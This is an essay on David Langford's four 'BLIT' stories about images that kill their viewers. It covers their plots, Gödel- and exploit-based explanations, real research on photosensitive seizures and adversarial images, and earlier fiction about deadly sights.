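# David Langford's "BLIT" (1988) and the picture that kills its viewer

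## The story and its three sequels

"BLIT" is a science fiction short story by the British writer David Langford about a picture that kills whoever looks at it. The magazine *Interzone* published it in issue 25, for September/October 1988. Page numbers in FantLab's *Interzone*, an entry in a Russian book database, suggest that the story fills only about seven pages of a later paperback anthology. Langford returned to the idea in "What Happened at Cambridge IV" (1990), "comp.basilisk FAQ" (1999) and "Different Kinds of Darkness" (2000), and his *Langford Bibliography* labels the four stories the "BLIT/infoterrorist" series. All four are in his collection *Different Kinds of Darkness* (2004, ebook 2015).

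Langford was born in Wales and took a physics degree at Oxford. In *David Langford*, the novelist Christopher Priest (1998) remembered first meeting him among a crowd of Oxford students at a London science fiction gathering. Langford worked as a weapons physicist and drew on those years for *The Leaky Establishment* (1984), a comic novel about the nuclear business. He later set up a software company with Priest, as Justin Richards noted in an interview with Langford for the British Computer Society. He also became known as a critic and as the editor of *Ansible*, a science fiction newsletter.

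In mythology, a basilisk is a reptile whose glance kills. In writing about these stories, the word means an image or other piece of information that harms whoever takes it in. SF Encyclopedia's *Basilisks*, an entry signed with Langford's initials, identifies a recurring theme in science fiction, the use of pure information as a weapon against mind or body. In "BLIT", the word reportedly appears only in a security marking, "SECRET * BASILISK". The story's own term is BLIT, short for Berryman Logical Image Technique, a fictional method of making such pictures. The characters also use the term for the pictures themselves.

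A fractal is a shape that shows more detail at every magnification, and a computer can often draw one by repeating a simple formula. Langford's lethal images look like fractals, and some appear in fractals that nobody designed as weapons.

### Robbo and the Parrot

Robbo, a racist, uses a stencil and spray paint to put a BLIT on walls in a mostly Asian district. The image is the Parrot, the earliest of the lethal images, named for its blurred, birdlike outline. He protects himself with shatter-goggles, which break up his view and scatter the pieces like a kaleidoscope. Anyone who passes later without goggles sees the whole image.

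The technique's inventor had a supercomputer, but Robbo needs only a stencil to reproduce the image. Langford wrote in *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?*, a magazine piece about the story, that terrorists would lay down their guns and instead paint hoardings, shop windows and London Underground carriages. Robbo is a street racist, and the image gives him a more dangerous kind of graffiti. Somebody still has to carry out the threat in a racist slogan, whereas the Parrot itself kills people who see it. Robbo can target Asian people only by choosing which street to paint, and the image will also kill anyone else who sees it there.

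The police catch him while he is spraying the door of a gay pub. Four of them look at the stencil and die.

At the station, Robbo overhears the surviving officers complaining that no law covers "brain hacking". They do not believe they can prosecute him for their colleagues' deaths, because the stencil is the only evidence of murder and anyone who looked at it to confirm that it is a BLIT would die. Robbo concludes that he will probably go free with a fine for graffiti.

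The officers' legal argument is rather weak. English law does not limit murder to particular weapons, and the deaths of four policemen who had looked at the same stencil would make a strong circumstantial case. A machine could also compare the stencil with a known copy of the Parrot, so that nobody had to look at either, but that copy is part of a subject the state has classified. The officers' difficulty comes partly from the weapon itself and partly from the secrecy around it, and the story is more persuasive about the secrecy. They are also tired men grumbling within a prisoner's hearing, and no lawyer in the story confirms their view.

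While waiting in a cell for the magistrate, Robbo idly begins to picture the Parrot. He has seen it many times through the goggles, but only in pieces, and now bits of the outline come back to him and start to fit together. He tries not to think about them, but the effort makes him think about them. He begs for alcohol, hoping to cloud his short-term memory, but the police see no medical reason to give him any. His brain completes the image, and it kills him.

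The ending is neat retribution, perhaps a little too neat. It also makes the Parrot a different kind of weapon, one that can kill through memory as well as sight. Robbo is not looking at the picture when he dies. His memory has assembled the pattern from the fragments he saw through his goggles, so the goggles only delayed the exposure. A person in this world can take every precaution while looking and still be in danger afterward.

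### The secret papers

Langford interrupts the account of Robbo's night with extracts from the official document marked BASILISK. The first extract identifies the Parrot and explains the acronym BLIT. V. Berryman, an artificial intelligence researcher, worked with C. M. Turner at a supercomputer facility called Cambridge IV, which later had a security breach, though the extract gives no details of it.

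The file in these passages tells the reader what the stencil is, who devised it and roughly where it escaped from, which nobody at the police station knows. The constables have four dead colleagues and a piece of evidence they dare not examine. Because the two strands alternate, the official information repeatedly appears beside scenes of people who could use it but do not have it.

The second extract turns from terrorism to a popular magazine that has encouraged its readers to generate a pattern called the Fractal Star on their computers. Zooming in on fractals was a real hobby among home computer owners in the 1980s, who enjoyed finding parts of the figure that nobody had looked at before. Certain areas of the Fractal Star have the effect of a BLIT when magnified, which leads to a catastrophe.

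This short episode, in which nobody means any harm, widens the premise more than anything Robbo does. The magazine has no stolen file or stencil, and its readers are only curious. If an innocent formula can contain a lethal pattern, locking up Berryman's work protects people only from Berryman's images. The police can at least arrest a criminal like Robbo, but they have nobody to arrest when the danger is a property of the formula itself.

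The last extract collects theories about why the images kill. One draws on Gödel's theorem in mathematical logic and treats a BLIT as a program that the human brain cannot safely run. Another proposes "memotoxins", poisons that the brain produces in itself. The experts have not settled the matter because the work keeps killing them. The policemen have the same problem, since anyone who inspects the evidence is then unable to report on it.

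### Where the Parrot came from

"What Happened at Cambridge IV" gives the details of the security breach. It appeared in November 1990 in David V. Barrett's anthology *Digital Dreams*, and Langford described it to Andrew Liptak in *Author Spotlight* as an account of the research that led to the first basilisk image. The story is a suicide note by the unnamed Deputy Director of Cambridge IV, a disguised government computer laboratory that is nearer to the Thames Valley than to Cambridge and is constantly threatened with budget cuts.

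The Deputy Director is infatuated with Vernon Berryman, who is working on images that compel the brain's attention. He tries several schemes to win Berryman money from Whitehall, including a fake act of sabotage. It goes wrong when the fire-prevention system seals the room where Ceri Turner, an American neurophysiologist whom the Deputy Director despises, is measuring her own brain activity. She dies with the recording running. Her recordings inspire Berryman to try to reproduce the "electromagnetic signature of death". He succeeds, but the department could not afford protective "scrambler glasses", and the Deputy Director finds him dead in his chair.

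By this point the narrator is mad, and he decides to look at the screen, as Berryman did. First he picks targets and decoys from a security watchlist and posts them disks containing the image data, hoping to start a terrorist movement. The image on Robbo's stencil presumably came from one of those disks.

"BLIT" hints at a breach, and the sequel attributes it to a senior official with access to the whole building, rather than to spies or hackers. Most of the motives in the sequel come from office life, such as a grant, a rivalry, or an attachment to a colleague. The state's own list of people to watch serves as the mailing list. Protective glasses exist and would probably have saved Berryman, but nobody had the budget for them. Langford knew this kind of institution from inside, and the comedy of departments and funding is the most convincing part of how the story explains the making of a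 terrible thing.

This origin does not fit easily with the first story's explanation. A recording of a dying brain is a different kind of thing from a logical trap, and the sequel does not make clear how one became the other.

### A net without pictures

On 2 December 1999 the scientific journal *Nature* printed the third story in "Futures", its department for very short fiction. "comp.basilisk FAQ" imitates a list of frequently asked questions for a newsgroup, a kind of internet text discussion board that was popular before the web took over. It consists of ten questions and the replies of whoever runs the group, with no plot or characters. Langford revised it, and the version on his website is dated 27 June 2006.

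The replies show a society that has given up pictures. Nobody may post an image file to any newsgroup, and in many countries doing so carries a mandatory death sentence. Websites need a government licence to display images, and officials rarely grant one. Anyone who uses more than plain text on a site or in an e-mail will lose the account. The group's compilers admit they miss television and the old, colourful web, but they think bringing them back is too risky.

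By now "basilisk" is the ordinary word for the images, and they have catalogue numbers. The Parrot is B-1 and is still the one terrorists most like to spray-paint. The Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California produced B-2, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology "disastrously" produced B-3. One reply mentions a B-756, which kills some viewers only when seen in a mirror and others only when seen directly, depending on which half of the brain is dominant. If the numbers run in order, there are hundreds of basilisks. Berryman's death evidently didn't slow the research, since other laboratories were already working on his speculations.

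Secrecy is now routine, and Langford plays it for laughs. Asked how a basilisk works, the compilers answer that they mustn't say, then summarise a popular-science article in which Berryman explained it. The authorities have suppressed his original paper with Turner, which appeared in *Nature* in 2001, a joke at the expense of the journal that printed the story. Asked whether Microsoft protects its software with basilisks, the compilers decline to comment. Asked about Cambridge IV, they reply that Berryman and most of the staff are generally believed to have died, so the public in this world has only a rumour of what readers know from the second story.

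The eighth question is whether the Mandelbrot set contains basilisks, which extends the danger of the Fractal Star to a real object. The answer is yes, in two families at symmetrical positions, visible under extreme magnification, but it doesn't give the locations ("No, we're not telling you where").

The Mandelbrot set is the best known of all fractals. A point *c* on the complex plane belongs to the set if *z*, starting at 0 and repeatedly replaced by *z*² + *c*, never runs off to infinity. Colouring the points by whether they belong, or by how fast *z* escapes, gives the familiar picture, whose edge reveals new detail at every magnification. The set is symmetrical about the horizontal axis, so a lethal region above the axis must have a mirror image below it, which is consistent with Langford's two symmetrical families.

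Banning images from the net also can't remove the basilisks in the Mandelbrot set. Plain text is the only thing people may still send each other, but the formula *z*² + *c* is plain text, and anyone with a computer can use it to draw the set. The authorities can keep secret only the coordinates of the basilisks, a pair of long numbers for each.

### The dark outside the school

The last story, *Different Kinds of Darkness*, first appeared in *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* in January 2000 and won a Hugo Award the following year. Lightspeed reprinted it in 2012. Its heroes are schoolchildren who do not understand their situation. For Jonathan and his friends, it is always dark outside the windows. This "second kind" of darkness, which also fills certain corridors inside the school, is completely black, and no torch shows anything in it.

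The children investigate and establish that teachers can spot a pupil inside a dark zone. They also notice that the school bus driver seems to see through a black windscreen. In the best experiment, Julie holds a mirror just inside the darkness and shines a torch at where it should be, and a bright spot appears on the wall behind her. Light can enter the dark and come out again, so the obstruction must be somewhere between the children's eyes and their perception, not in the air.

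Each child has a computer chip in the optic nerves, implanted with the parents' agreement, that blocks the view of any place where a BLIT might be displayed. Terrorists have made such places common. One of them broke into a BBC studio and showed the Parrot on live television, killing millions. The Deep Greens, the group that attacks schools, object to the chips themselves, so the children are targets because they have them.

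Meanwhile, Khalid, one of Jonathan's friends, has found a picture in the school photocopier. He does not know that it is the Trembler, a weaker BLIT that causes convulsions but does not normally kill. Some countries put it on posters for riot control, and the school shows it to leavers for two seconds, under medical supervision, during a talk about the chips. Khalid founds a secret society, the Shudder Club, whose members stare at the picture for as long as they can bear. Five seconds earns full membership. Khalid manages eighteen seconds and later twenty, ten times the official dose. Jonathan reaches eight seconds at one meeting, later struggles to ten, and ends with a record of ten and a half.

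Then someone pins the Parrot to the outside of the school door. The caretaker opens the door, glances at the sheet and drops dead. Jonathan grabs the paper and crumples it before the crowd behind him can see it, but he has already seen it. He loses consciousness and later wakes in the sickroom, still sane, which astonishes the anti-terrorist squad. Mr. Whitcutt, the old mathematics teacher, supposes that the club has stumbled on "a sort of vaccination process". The Trembler and the Parrot plainly belong to the same family, and a young brain that has practised resisting the weaker image can survive the stronger one.

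The story's only evidence for this is Jonathan. He and the caretaker both had only a glimpse, so a short exposure does not explain the difference between them. But the caretaker was an adult as well as untrained, so age may also have mattered, and Whitcutt himself partly credits "young, flexible minds". The training is also dangerous. Harry, a new recruit with borderline epilepsy, has a seizure at his first look and bites his tongue. Whitcutt has good reason to say that anyone who had thought of such a programme would not have dared to try it.

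The rescue reverses the logic of "BLIT". Robbo's repeated, partial contact with the Parrot killed him because the fragments he saw stayed in his memory and added up. The children forget what the Trembler looks like between meetings but keep the ability to stand it. Langford does not explain why repeated exposure kills Robbo and protects the children, but he moves the defence from equipment to people. Goggles, bans and chips all work by keeping the picture out, and each fails when a little gets through. The chips fail at the school door because they black out places, and once the door swings inward, the sheet is in a place where the children can see.

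The same feature makes the chips useful for things other than safety. Khalid points out to the Principal that the school has blacked out indoor corridors just to keep pupils away from them, and she pretends not to hear. Pupils get control of their own chips only when they leave. Walking back to class, Jonathan realises that with different programming the chip could blind him to everything. His reward for saving the school is his first real sunset, over roofs and satellite dishes, which the staff quickly arrange by radio link.

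The review *March Books 6) Different Kinds of Darkness* describes the sequence as one idea in four styles: police procedural, academic politics, usenet document and schoolboy yarn. The stories do not share a consistent history. In the FAQ television is gone, while Jonathan has watched sunsets on video and his teacher says only that programmes no longer go out live. The FAQ dates Berryman's paper to 2001, but Whitcutt puts the discovery at the end of the twentieth century. Some of these differences may reflect a world that is slowly becoming less afraid, or characters repeating hearsay about a subject that their governments have classified. Others are probably there because Langford returned to the idea over twelve years and adapted it to each story.

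## How a picture could stop a brain

Langford started from mathematics. He recalled in *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?* that he had read Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a popular book about logic, minds and self-reference, and separately "a lot about the imperfections of pattern-recognition software". Hofstadter explains Gödel's incompleteness theorem by building a kind of Trojan Horse inside a system of mathematical proof. Langford wondered whether an image could do the same to human sight, which has to make sense of a rather poor picture on the retina. He wrote that the ideas came together "in a blaze of implausibility". He told Liptak that he had been set off by the book's description of a recording that destroys the machine built to play it.

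### Hofstadter's record player

The recording comes from a dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise. Their friend the Crab has bought a record player that he believes can reproduce any sound. The Tortoise gets its design, works out which sounds would shake it to pieces, and brings the Crab a record of them called "I Cannot Be Played on Record Player 1". The Crab plays it, and the machine falls apart. He buys a better one, and the Tortoise makes a new record to break that one.

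Hofstadter explains that the record player stands for a formal system, a set of axioms with fixed rules for deriving further statements from them. A record stands for a statement, and a playable record for a theorem, a statement that the system can derive. The Tortoise's record stands for a true statement that the system cannot derive. Only a high-fidelity player is at risk, because a low-fidelity one reproduces sound too poorly to create the fatal vibrations. Similarly, Gödel's theorem applies only to systems strong enough to express basic arithmetic.

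Gödel published the theorem in 1931. He gave every statement and proof in the system a code number, so that statements about numbers could also be statements about proofs. He then constructed a statement, G, that amounts to "G has no proof in this system". If the system proved G, it could also prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G. That makes G true, so a system that proves only truths cannot refute it either. J. Barkley Rosser later built a slightly different statement that the system can neither prove nor refute as long as it is consistent.

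Alan Turing found a related limit on computers in 1936. It concerns a tester that could always tell whether a program will finish or run forever. In *Paradoxes of Impossibility*, John D. Norton calls this tester a universal crash detector, because a program that never finishes looks frozen to its user. He writes it as HALTS(X, Y), which gives 1 if program X stops when it runs on input Y, and 0 if it never stops. Every program has a code number, so one program can serve as the input to another, or to itself.

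Suppose someone has written the tester and builds a second program, NEMESIS, around it. Given a number X, NEMESIS computes HALTS(X, X), which is 1 if program X stops when run on its own code number and 0 if it doesn't. If the result is 1, NEMESIS loops forever. If the result is 0, it outputs 1 and stops.

The tester fails when NEMESIS runs on its own code number. If the tester gives 1, for "stops", NEMESIS loops forever. If the tester gives 0, for "never stops", NEMESIS stops at once. A tester that never produces a result has failed too. So nobody can write a tester that is right about every program.

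### The argument in the stories

The fullest explanations of the lethal images are in *comp.basilisk FAQ* and in Mr. Whitcutt's mathematics lesson in the last story. Together they give an argument with four steps:

1. The human mind is a formal, deterministic system, so fixed rules settle what it does next.
2. Every such system can be crashed by some input, in this case a thought that the mind is "physically or logically incapable of thinking".
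3. A picture can carry that thought in through the optic nerves, which have to accept it.
4. The brain stops and the viewer dies.

"BLIT" itself also offers the rival "memotoxin" theory, in which the brain poisons itself.

The step about the optic nerves is the cleverest because it gives the brain a problem it can't refuse. A mathematician can stop working on an unprovable statement, but nobody can look at a printed word in a familiar language and decide not to read it. Still, the optic nerves carry only a pattern of signals about light. The brain would have to turn that pattern into the fatal thought, and the stories do not explain how it could assemble a thought that it is incapable of thinking.

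Calling the mind a formal system is more doubtful. Gödel's theorem applies to consistent systems that produce proofs. People hold contradictory beliefs and get sums wrong, and recognising a bird is not deriving a theorem. Even if a computer could simulate every neuron, and the simulation were a formal system, the unprovable statement would be a fact about numbers that the simulation's rules leave open. The simulated person need not find it hard to look at.

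Whitcutt's version of the mathematics is wrong as stated. In the Lightspeed reprint, he tells the class that every computer has some problem that will "crash it and stop it dead". Many of the pupils nod because their own programs crash all the time. Turing proved that no single program can correctly determine whether every other program will halt. Many programs never hang on any input. Norton gives a two-instruction example that erases a row of letters from left to right and stops at the first blank, however long the row is.

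Norton also notes that the limit depends on having infinitely many possible inputs. If the inputs and outputs are finite, a program can contain a table with the right output for each input. The usual proof that some tasks are beyond any program lists all the programs and constructs a task that gives a different output from each of them on at least one input. Norton tries this with three inputs and two outputs, which allow only eight possible tasks (2 × 2 × 2), and the supposedly new task is already on the list, at number eight. An eye has a finite number of receptors, and each can distinguish only so many levels of light, so the number of different glances is enormous but finite. A glance could still be dangerous, but neither theorem guarantees that one is, and any danger would have to come from the way the brain happens to be built.

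The last step, from a crash to a death, has the least support. G does not harm the system that cannot prove it, and the system can still prove everything it could before. The closest thing in logic to a smashed record player is an inconsistent system, and G does not make a consistent system inconsistent. NEMESIS does no damage either, and the computer runs until somebody presses a key.

Even if a picture could freeze the visual parts of the brain, the viewer would probably survive, because the brainstem keeps a person breathing and the heart has its own pacemaker cells. People who lose their visual cortex to a stroke go blind but survive. The memotoxin explains death better, because a poison could spread from the visual areas to the ones that control breathing. Something slightly similar happens in very long seizures, when nerve cells can release so much glutamate, a chemical they use to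 signal to one another, that it kills neighbouring cells. But that takes many minutes, while the school caretaker in the last story is dead before he hits the ground.

The comparison with Gödel also makes it hard to explain why the Parrot kills nearly everyone who sees it. The Tortoise needs the design of the Crab's machine and has to make a new record for each replacement. Gödel's statement G is likewise specific to one system. If a mathematician adds G to the axioms, the new system proves it in one line but has an unprovable statement of its own. Human brains differ, so a thought that one brain could not think should leave many others unharmed.

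### A flaw in one design

The software Langford had been reading about suggests a better model. An exploit is an input that takes advantage of a mistake in one particular program. Norton's chapter mentions an ordinary mistake in the editor he used to write it. Picking a background colour and then changing it freezes the whole program, and he has to restart it. No theorem makes this freeze unavoidable, and a better-written editor would handle the same clicks.

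Attackers can use such mistakes to do more than freeze a screen. In November 1988, soon after "BLIT" appeared, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that spread across the early internet. One of its methods was to send 536 characters to a network service that had room for only 512. On VAX computers running a common version of Unix, the extra characters overwrote neighbouring memory and made the machine carry out Morris's instructions. On Sun computers, the same message only crashed the service.

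The exploit explanation fits the stories much better than the Gödel one. Human brains develop from very similar genes, so almost everybody could share a single flaw, as thousands of VAXes did. The explanation also makes sense of B-756, the image in the FAQ that kills some people only when they see it in a mirror. An exploit may well depend on which way round its parts are, whereas reflecting an argument doesn't change its logic. The schoolchildren's resistance is easier to understand too, because practice might strengthen a weak point in the visual system but can't help anyone prove an unprovable statement.

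The Gödel version is sinister because, if the theorem applied to sight, a basilisk would have to exist. The exploit model lacks that certainty. An exploit requires a flaw in the design, and the flaw must also connect with something vital. Morris's message was dangerous because the VAX kept incoming data beside information that controlled what it did next. Whether human vision has a comparable weakness is a medical question.

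### Flicker and stripes

Some images can disrupt the brain. In photosensitive epilepsy, flashing lights or certain patterns set off seizures, which are bursts of abnormal electrical activity. Doctors test for it by flashing a lamp at different rates while they record the patient's brain waves. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* gives estimates from 0.3% to 8% for the share of people with an abnormal response, but only about 1 person in 4,000 has the condition. A seizure starts only if the stimulus excites a critical population of neurons in the visual cortex. As with a BLIT, the viewer does not have to understand what they see to be affected.

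The best-known incident came in December 1997, nine years after Langford's story, when an episode of the Japanese cartoon *Pokémon* showed a red and blue flicker, at twelve flashes a second, for about four to six seconds. *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy* reports that 685 children had seizures. It was the first seizure for 76% of the patients, according to *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings*, and most of the seizures were convulsive. Takahashi and colleagues (1998) later studied nearly 700 people, mostly children. *Photo-Dependent Reflex Seizures*, a review, summarises their work as showing that a dim, deep red flicker can bring out a sensitivity that healthy young people did not know they had. Harry's fit in "Different Kinds of Darkness" is therefore one of the more realistic events in the series, since he too seems to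 learn of his condition from the picture.

The broadcast also recalls the Parrot's appearance on live television in that story. But the cartoon had an audience of millions and gave seizures to fewer than one viewer in a thousand, and none of them died. A few people with epilepsy do die suddenly after a convulsive seizure, apparently because their breathing fails and then their heart. This is the closest thing to a real way for a picture to kill someone, but most viewers would not have a seizure, and death is a rare complication for those who do.

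Regulators knew which features had caused the harm and could measure them, so they did not need to abolish pictures, as the authorities in the FAQ do. The resulting rules restrict flashes faster than three a second, flashing areas larger than a quarter of the screen, and some moving patterns and changes of colour and brightness. *Red-light flashing pens and seizures in children* links the rules to a fall in television seizures in Japan. It also describes two children whose seizures came from flashing toy pens, so the rules for broadcasters have not dealt with every source.

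One symptom of television-induced seizures closely resembles the effect studied in Berryman's early research on images that compel attention. According to *Reflex Epilepsy*, about 10% of patients with these seizures feel "drawn like a magnet" to the set before a convulsion. Being near the screen raises the risk of a seizure, so the attraction adds to the danger.

The Parrot is a stencilled shape on a wall, so a better comparison than flashing light is still patterns, some of which can also provoke seizures. Wilkins and colleagues (1979) tested 21 patients aged 6 to 31 and found that 16 were sensitive to plain flicker and 19 to patterned flicker. The study was small and had no comparison group, but later work has described the dangerous patterns quite precisely. Regular stripes are the worst. *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress* explains that the risk is highest near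 three cycles per degree of the visual field, where a cycle is one dark stripe and one light one. On a page held 57 centimetres from the eye, that is three pairs of stripes per centimetre. The risk also rises with brightness and contrast, and with size, because a larger pattern stimulates a larger area of visual cortex.

Small changes make a pattern much less likely to provoke seizures. According to *Applications of dynamic gratings in neuro-ophthalmic disorders*, checkerboards are less likely to provoke them than stripes, and red and green stripes of equal brightness do not provoke them.

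Such stripes may have this effect because they are rare in nature. *Sensitization and Habituation of Hyper-Excitation to Constant Presentation of Pattern-Glare Stimuli* reports the view that they push the brain beyond the range of input it evolved to process. That is very close to an exploit, and to the "Godelian shock input" in Langford's invented report, which he describes as data incompatible with the brain's internal representation.

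A fractal is also a strange choice of weapon, because fractals have detail at every scale, as many natural scenes roughly do, while the risky gratings concentrate their contrast at one scale. A designer who followed the medical evidence would probably choose a large block of plain stripes. The Trembler, a black-and-white pattern that reminds Jonathan of Op Art, is closer to that design than the Parrot is. The Parrot's size is another weakness, since a stencil across the street fills very little of anyone's view.

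Most brains also seem to have some protection against strong patterns. High-contrast gratings produce fast rhythms in the visual cortex, called gamma oscillations, and the patterns that produce the strongest rhythms may be the same ones that provoke seizures. Normally the rhythm weakens when a large grating moves faster. *Visual gamma oscillations predict sensory sensitivity in females* suggests that this weakening may protect the brain, and mentions a patient with epilepsy whose rhythm did not weaken. One patient is weak evidence, but the idea would help explain why the same stripes give one person a seizure and barely affect another.

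In Langford's last story, Whitcutt thinks that young, flexible minds can learn to resist what kills an adult. In real life, photosensitivity peaks between the ages of 7 and 19 (Gómez-Galán, Marchese and Vetri, *Pediatric epilepsy in the screen society*, 2026), so the teenagers in a real Shudder Club would be among the people most at risk from a pattern that can trigger seizures.

### Tinted stripes and altered photographs

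A picture can also have a lasting effect on people who have no illness. The psychologist Celeste McCollough reported in 1965 that if people look back and forth for several minutes between, say, red vertical stripes and green horizontal ones, black-and-white vertical stripes afterwards look faintly green and horizontal ones faintly pink. Ordinary afterimages fade in seconds, but Jones and Holding (1975) found that 15 minutes of this could produce an effect that lasted for months. Knowing that the colours are false does not make them go away. An image can therefore change how someone sees long after it has gone, which is roughly what Robbo fears in his cell, but this effect takes minutes of steady looking and only tints some stripes slightly.

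Langford's interest in the failings of pattern-recognition software remains relevant. Researchers can now alter a photograph so slightly that it looks much the same to a person but makes a program mistake a cat for a dog. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) flashed altered photographs at people for about a fifteenth of a second and found that their answers shifted towards the program's mistake. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) let people look for as long as they liked at two versions of the same photograph and asked, for instance, which was more like a cat. People picked the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 255. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) produced much larger shifts by designing the changes with networks trained to withstand such tampering. So human and machine vision share some weaknesses, but the altered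 photographs only changed the answers that people and programs gave and didn't stop either from working.

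## Earlier deadly images and what Langford added

Some readers credit "BLIT" with introducing the basilisk to science fiction, and cite Beth Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018) in support. Singler examines how an online forum reacted to a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence, and how religion influenced that reaction. Her article lists "BLIT" among its references, but it is weak evidence that Langford came first because it is not a history of deadly images in fiction.

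Langford himself claims much less credit for the idea. He told Liptak that the critic John Clute urged him to write the SF Encyclopedia entry on basilisks, which lists about twenty works older than "BLIT", the earliest from 1830. Authors usually like their ideas to look new, so his modest account deserves some trust. The older works describe quite different kinds of harm, though, and some are much closer to the Parrot than others.

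### Sights too terrible to bear

In Greek myth, anyone who looks at the gorgon Medusa turns to stone. Perseus cuts off her head while watching her reflection in a polished shield, then carries the head in a bag and uses it against his enemies. The idea of a deadly sight that a careful person can carry as a weapon is therefore ancient, and Robbo's goggles protect him as the shield protected Perseus. But only Medusa's real face is dangerous. Her reflection is harmless, and the Greeks painted gorgon heads on shields and buildings without fear. The Parrot is a picture that itself kills, and every copy is as deadly as the first.

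In the earliest known description of the mythical basilisk, by the Greek poet Nicander of Colophon, the snake cannot kill with its sight, breath or hiss. Later writers gave it those powers, partly through copying errors and partly by borrowing from accounts of other venomous creatures.

Horror writers continued to use the theme. In the version of the last story that Lightspeed reprinted, Mr. Whitcutt finds Berryman's death ironic because people had been writing ghost stories about fatal sights for centuries. Robert W. Chambers's *The King in Yellow* (1895) features a play that damages its readers' sanity. H. P. Lovecraft's stories contain a similar book, the *Necronomicon*, and beings that nobody can look at and stay sane. Langford credits Lovecraft with making these beings essentially alien rather than supernatural, which brought them closer to science fiction. Still, Lovecraft's characters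 usually break down because of what they have learned about the universe, while the Parrot, which looks vaguely like a bird, doesn't reveal anything.

Jorge Luis Borges's "The Zahir" (1949) is closer to what Robbo experiences in his last hours. In it, a man sees a coin that gradually fills his mind. Like Robbo, he can't stop thinking about what he saw, even after he looks away. Unlike Langford's image, the coin takes over his attention without stopping his brain.

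### Too much knowledge

In Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud* (1957), an intelligent cloud of gas arrives from space and offers to share its knowledge with scientists on Earth. The cloud means well, but those who try to absorb the knowledge die of mental overload. The knowledge is dangerous only because human brains are too small for it.

In Piers Anthony's *Macroscope* (1969), the harm is deliberate. The "Destroyer sequence" is an interstellar transmission that starts as a visual lesson in symbolic logic and gets harder until it reaches concepts that wipe out the mind of anyone clever enough to understand them. Langford's fictional *comp.basilisk FAQ* explains it as a way to keep galactic communications private by erasing the minds of eavesdroppers.

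Like the Parrot, the Destroyer has something to do with logic and reaches the brain through ordinary eyesight. But it is a sequence that the viewer has to follow, and someone who loses track early on is safe. It would probably not have harmed Robbo or the school caretaker, who only glanced at a sheet of paper.

### Fatal jokes

Oliver Wendell Holmes's comic poem "The Height of the Ridiculous" (1830) is about a writer whose verses are so funny that his servant collapses in a fit while reading them. The writer nurses him for ten days and never again dares to be as funny as he can. In the first episode of *Monty Python's Flying Circus*, broadcast in 1969 in the same month that *Macroscope* appeared, a man writes the funniest joke in the world and dies laughing, and the British army turns the joke into a weapon.

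The Python sketch has a good deal in common with "BLIT". The joke kills its author first, and then people who come to investigate. To translate it into German safely, the army gives each translator a single word. One translator accidentally sees two words and spends several weeks in hospital. Robbo's goggles in "BLIT" also rely on fragments being harmless, and he dies when the fragments join up. The soldiers who shout the German version of the joke across the battlefield survive because they don't know German. Langford told Liptak that he noticed the connection with Python only later, and then worked the sketch into the FAQ.

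A deadly joke or story, such as the one in Ambrose Bierce's "The Suitable Surroundings" (1889), has to be understood, so anyone who cannot read the language is safe. The Parrot is an image and can kill viewers whatever language they read.

### Patterns that need no understanding

In several older works, an image affects viewers even if they don't understand it. The alien Rull in A. E. van Vogt's *The War Against the Rull* (1959), assembled from his magazine stories of the 1940s, fight with "nerve lines", simple patterns that make whoever sees them carry out hypnotic commands, whereas Langford's Parrot stops the viewer's brain.

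J. B. Priestley's *The Shapes of Sleep* (1962) is about shapes that force particular emotions on people, and advertisers want to use them. The FAQ calls it "a remarkable near-miss", which seems fair. Priestley's shapes work on anyone who sees them, and an advertiser would presumably want to print them by the thousand, but they don't kill.

In John Russell Fearn's *The Lonely Astronomer* (1953), a murder mystery set in a locked observatory, the culprit is a spider from Venus that has spun webs over the telescope's lens. Seeing the webs damages the astronomer's brain, and he strangles himself. The story appeared 35 years before "BLIT" and is one of the closest precedents for the Parrot, because a pattern injures the brain of a man who has no implant and does not need to understand what he is looking at.

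In the television film that introduced the character Max Headroom, shown in Britain in 1985, highly compressed advertisements called "blipverts" make some viewers explode. These too work through sight and sound, on an ordinary television set.

William Gibson's "black ice" is better known than any of these and less like the Parrot. Gibson introduced it in "Burning Chrome" (1982) and made it famous in the novel *Neuromancer* (1984). "Ice" stands for Intrusion Countermeasures Electronics, software that guards a computer system. Black ice can kill intruders because Gibson's hackers connect their nervous systems directly to the network. In *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?*, Langford finds it "unsurprising" that companies would attack hackers by the same route. Anyone who stays unconnected is safe from black ice, and the FAQ describes basilisks as far deadlier because they need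 no physical contact.

In Gregory Benford's *Great Sky River* (1987), machines kill humans and invade their minds through electronic systems built into the humans' bodies to extend their senses. The novel therefore belongs with black ice, though some readers count it as an earlier basilisk story because the machines kill people and invade their minds. Langford doesn't mention it in the FAQ or the Encyclopedia entry.

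### Cherniak's riddle

The most serious challenge to Langford's originality is "The Riddle of the Universe and Its Solution", a story the philosopher Christopher Cherniak published in 1978. Hofstadter and Dennett reprinted it in *The Mind's I* (1981), an anthology about minds and selves, with their own commentary of about ten pages, which is longer than the story.

Cherniak wrote the story as an official report to a public close to panic. The first victim is Dizzard, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who is using computers to prove theorems. His colleagues find him sitting at his terminal, unresponsive with his eyes open, and he dies in hospital. A graduate student takes over his project and soon falls into the same state, and more cases follow. Something in Dizzard's material, which people call the Riddle, puts anyone who comes across it into a coma. The investigators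 cannot separate it from the mass of data around it because whoever identifies it becomes the next victim.

The report tentatively explains the Riddle as "the Gödel sentence for the human Turing machine". A Turing machine is Alan Turing's simple mathematical model of a computer. The suggestion is that if the mind is such a machine, there may be an input it cannot safely process, much as a formal system has a statement it cannot prove. This explanation appeared ten years before "BLIT" and contains the main idea behind Berryman's work, and the same objections apply to it.

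Cherniak had a professional interest in the limits of minds. His 1977 doctoral thesis was about beliefs and logical abilities, and his book *Minimal Rationality* (1986) starts from the fact that people are finite. Nobody has the time or memory to see every logical consequence of what they believe, as a perfectly rational person would. In the story, he made a limit on what people can work out dangerous.

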